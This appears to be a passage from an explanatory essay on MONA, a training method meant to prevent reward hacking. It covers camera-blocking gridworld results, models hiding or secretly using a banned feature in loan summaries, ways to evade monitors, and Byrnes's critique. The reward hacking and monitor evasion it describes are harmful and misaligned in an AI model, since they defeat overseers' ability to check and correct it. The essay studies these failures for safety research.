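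The third environment was a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the program to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the game. The program could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the figures in the first two columns below from the original team's released data and ran a small experiment for the third.

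| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the task as intended** | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| **Blocks the camera and scores twice** | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks because the approval came from the values of a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced this approval with the predictions of simple models trained on examples. The best program trained this way never cheated, but it also seldom did the task, and a program with so little skill has little chance to cheat. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might have improved it or brought the cheating back.

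In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with a program that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. The method can therefore correct this behavior as well as keep a program from discovering it.

The researchers chose all three environments because ordinary training leads to cheating in them. They also tried a game of repeated auctions, where they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but didn't settle on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. The experiments show that MONA can stop this kind of cheating, but they don't measure how often real training would produce it.

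### A limit built in on purpose

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what actually happens after the step. A test of this rule on the loan task replaced the rater with rollouts, in which a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary and the summary received the resulting reward. The model went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in its summaries, because hints about it led the fixed copy to the right answer.

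MONA rules out methods such as *Math-Shepherd* that turn final results into step scores without human judgement. These methods are attractive because they keep the overseer's mistakes out of the scores. But they pass any flaw in the final reward back to earlier steps, which MONA is designed to prevent.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help *her* finish the task. A less restrictive way is to ask whether it would help the program finish, since she may be able to judge a plan she couldn't carry out. She could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The least restrictive way is to wait for the real result and reward the step accordingly, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

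The MONA paper also proves two results about how well a MONA program can perform. If the approval equals the value of the next position under the best possible play, MONA finds the best policy. If the approval equals the value under an expert's play, the program does at least as well as the expert from every position. The second result follows because the program always picks the step with the highest $Q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the expert's policy, which amounts to one round of policy iteration.

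In the earlier example with two openings, the experts won 60% of their games and the best policy won 80%. A MONA program trained with the experts' values as approval would win 65%, more than the experts, but it would never try the opening that looks bad at first, because it gets no credit for later gains. MONA also loses the protection of potential-based shaping, because the reward that makes up for an unfair rating comes later and MONA doesn't count it.

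A system trained with MONA can surpass human performance, but it will not learn strategies that make no sense to the overseer, even excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. In *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) call this a worthwhile trade for sufficiently superhuman systems. They expect a MONA-trained system to gain from working at a speed and scale that people can't match, and from explaining new ideas well enough to win approval.

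Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would never have thought of it himself. He therefore thought that an agent trained on his approval might become much better at research than he is, and that better researchers could train a better agent. He didn't claim that such an agent would match the best one that could be trained on results with a well-specified reward.

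The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and Shah commented that little serious hacking was occurring. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 suggests that this has changed, at least in software tests.

### Could the cost be everything?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticised the same idea under another name in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), a year and a half before MONA appeared. He describes a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky. The AI thinks for a limited time, possibly hours, without access to the internet or people, and then proposes a step. Auditors judge a small sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Training on each verdict changes only the thinking that led to that proposal.

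Byrnes accepts that this avoids accidentally rewarding an AI for seizing money or influence. He objects because he thinks it will severely limit what advanced systems can achieve, and may prevent them from achieving anything significant. He gives three main reasons.

One problem with human approval is that auditors lack context. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This could be an excellent question, but an auditor can't tell without knowing most of the design. She must also mark down all the similar proposals that lead nowhere, because the AI is trained to get her approval rather than to finish the aeroplane. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is useful, and that she approves it along with 1% of the others. Only about one approved proposal in 11 is then useful. If one proposal in a million is useful, the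 figure falls to about one in 10,000.

The second reason concerns gathering information. An AI working on laser sensors might say it is unsure about the safety rules and ask to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't see whether it is really unsure. She can reward requests that look informative to her, but those may not settle the AI's own doubts.

Finally, the AI won't take actions that are good for reasons people can't follow. Byrnes, too, gives move 37 as his example. He thinks long audits with AI help would reduce this problem but not remove it.

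Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does during a lifetime. Such a system would build its own model of the world, plan with it, and keep revising its estimates of which plans go well. Most of its knowledge would come from experience that its auditors didn't share. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. These first learn from human writing, so people should be able to assess many of their proposals. He also allows that keeping human approval may lose nothing in present systems, and may even help, and he worries that there are good answers to his objections.

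In the comments on the MONA post, a reader raised a similar worry about a general-purpose agent that uses a computer, and Shah gave a partial answer using the example of booking a restaurant table. An overseer might approve a click on the wrong link, but she would then see the wrong page and approve going back. A mistaken approval does little harm if the mistake shows quickly and can be undone, which is often not the case when designing an aeroplane.

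Byrnes reports that Karnofsky is more hopeful, mainly about safety. Karnofsky accepts that an AI might still develop dangerous goals that its training never rewarded, but considers this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. He therefore thinks removing the second danger would be substantial progress, and perhaps enough. Byrnes replies that long private thinking teaches an AI to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors, which would help it pursue a goal of its own. On how much is lost by keeping human approval, Byrnes records only that Karnofsky disagrees with him, so Lindner's experience with research proposals is the better-documented argument that the loss could be moderate.

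### A move that no overseer can foresee

Suppose that a strange move wins 70% of games, but every overseer forecasts 40%, no matter how long she studies it. A familiar move wins 55%, and she forecasts that correctly. A MONA program will keep playing the familiar move, however many games it finishes. A small bonus for recognised moves was easier to overcome, because a line that won 70% of games still earned more. MONA therefore comes much closer than such a bonus to the "impenetrable ceiling" that Silver and Sutton describe.

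Filan, who follows computer Go closely, suspected that a top professional might have approved of Move 37, though a strong amateur would not. He noted that Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time instead of dismissing it, and that commentators began to see its point once it was on the board. Many of the new openings that programs discovered also look wrong at first but make sense about ten moves later, in a game of around 200. An overseer who can read that far ahead could approve them. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur, or of a program at that level, to measure how far it surpasses its overseer.

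Even a move that really is unforeseeable matters little if there are good alternatives. The opening of a Go game usually has them, so a program that never plays the strangest move gives up very little, and Byrnes's prediction would be wrong for Go.

Training with human approval could keep a program from finishing research projects in which some steps have no substitute. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, and each has a 2% chance of being both indispensable and impossible for an overseer to appreciate in advance. The program would then finish $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, of such projects. At 5% per step, it would finish fewer than 1%. The loss from requiring approval therefore depends on how often a task has only one way forward, and nobody has measured this for the tasks that matter most.

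Move 37 also tests Karnofsky's hope. An overseer who can't follow a brilliant step can't tell it from the first step of a scheme to tamper with the reward, and MONA blocks both. Suppose that 90% of such steps are good and gain 1 unit each, while the other 10% each do 20 units of harm. Allowing them all loses $2.0 - 0.9 = 1.1$ units per step on average, so blocking them is right. If the harm were only 5 units, allowing them would gain 0.4. Move 37 is a poor guide to tasks where the reward may be wrong, because the rules of Go define winning and so there is no such harm to weigh against the gain.

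Approval can also fail when an overseer understands only part of a plan, a risk this calculation leaves out. In Filan's example, the overseer approves a plan because she can see that it will make a profit but not that it will do so dishonestly. She would not have been impressed if she had understood less, and would have objected if she had understood more. Lindner thought a person who thinks a plan through would be unlikely to see the profit and miss the dishonesty, but conceded that a similar failure could happen with a prediction market, whose traders might bet on the profit without caring where it comes from.

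### Mixing approval with results

One compromise is to train on results but let the overseer veto steps. This is much less restrictive than rewarding steps according to her forecast of their value, because she only has to see that a strange move does no harm, not why it is good, so a Go program trained this way could still discover move 37.

The program may learn to get around the veto. The loan monitor worked much like a ban on mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model avoided mentioning it but still used it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. Rewarding a model's written reasoning raises a similar concern. As of September 2026, OpenAI keeps graders from seeing that reasoning during training, so the model gets no reward for making it look innocent.

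In the discussion of the MONA post, one reader suggested that a weaker, trusted model could make the decisions, taking advice from a stronger model and rejecting any advice it judged unethical. The stronger model would earn reward only when the weaker one approved of its advice. Another commenter replied that if the weaker model also trained on results, it would gradually learn to accept any advice that raised its reward, so its veto would no longer be a safeguard. If it didn't train on results, the arrangement would amount to MONA.

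A designer could instead let the program learn from results in a simulation and require approval for what it does in the world. An engineering program could test thousands of strange wing shapes on a computer, and an overseer would decide which to build. She would see the test results as well as the idea, so she could accept a shape whose merit she hadn't foreseen. However, the program would learn to exploit any error in the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues consider a related scheme, in which simulated results supply the approval, and conclude that it gives up most of MONA's benefits. That scheme removes only the incentive to exploit features of the world that the simulation lacks. The compromise suits Go best, because the rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly.

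The third option is to require approval only where mistakes would be serious. A program might learn from results when it drafts a document and from approval when it moves money. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using MONA early for such special cases, where developers can't tolerate even rare failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them. But the designer has to know beforehand which steps are dangerous, and the early steps of a plan may look trivial.

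A designer can adjust the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the program learns to look. With a horizon of one step, training is fully short-sighted, and with a horizon as long as the task, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the camera environment, a longer horizon helped programs trained with poor approval to complete the task, but beyond a certain length they began to block the camera. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the longest safe horizon grew. They could find this limit because they had built the trick into the game. A designer who doesn't know what tricks are possible has to guess how many steps the shortest one takes.
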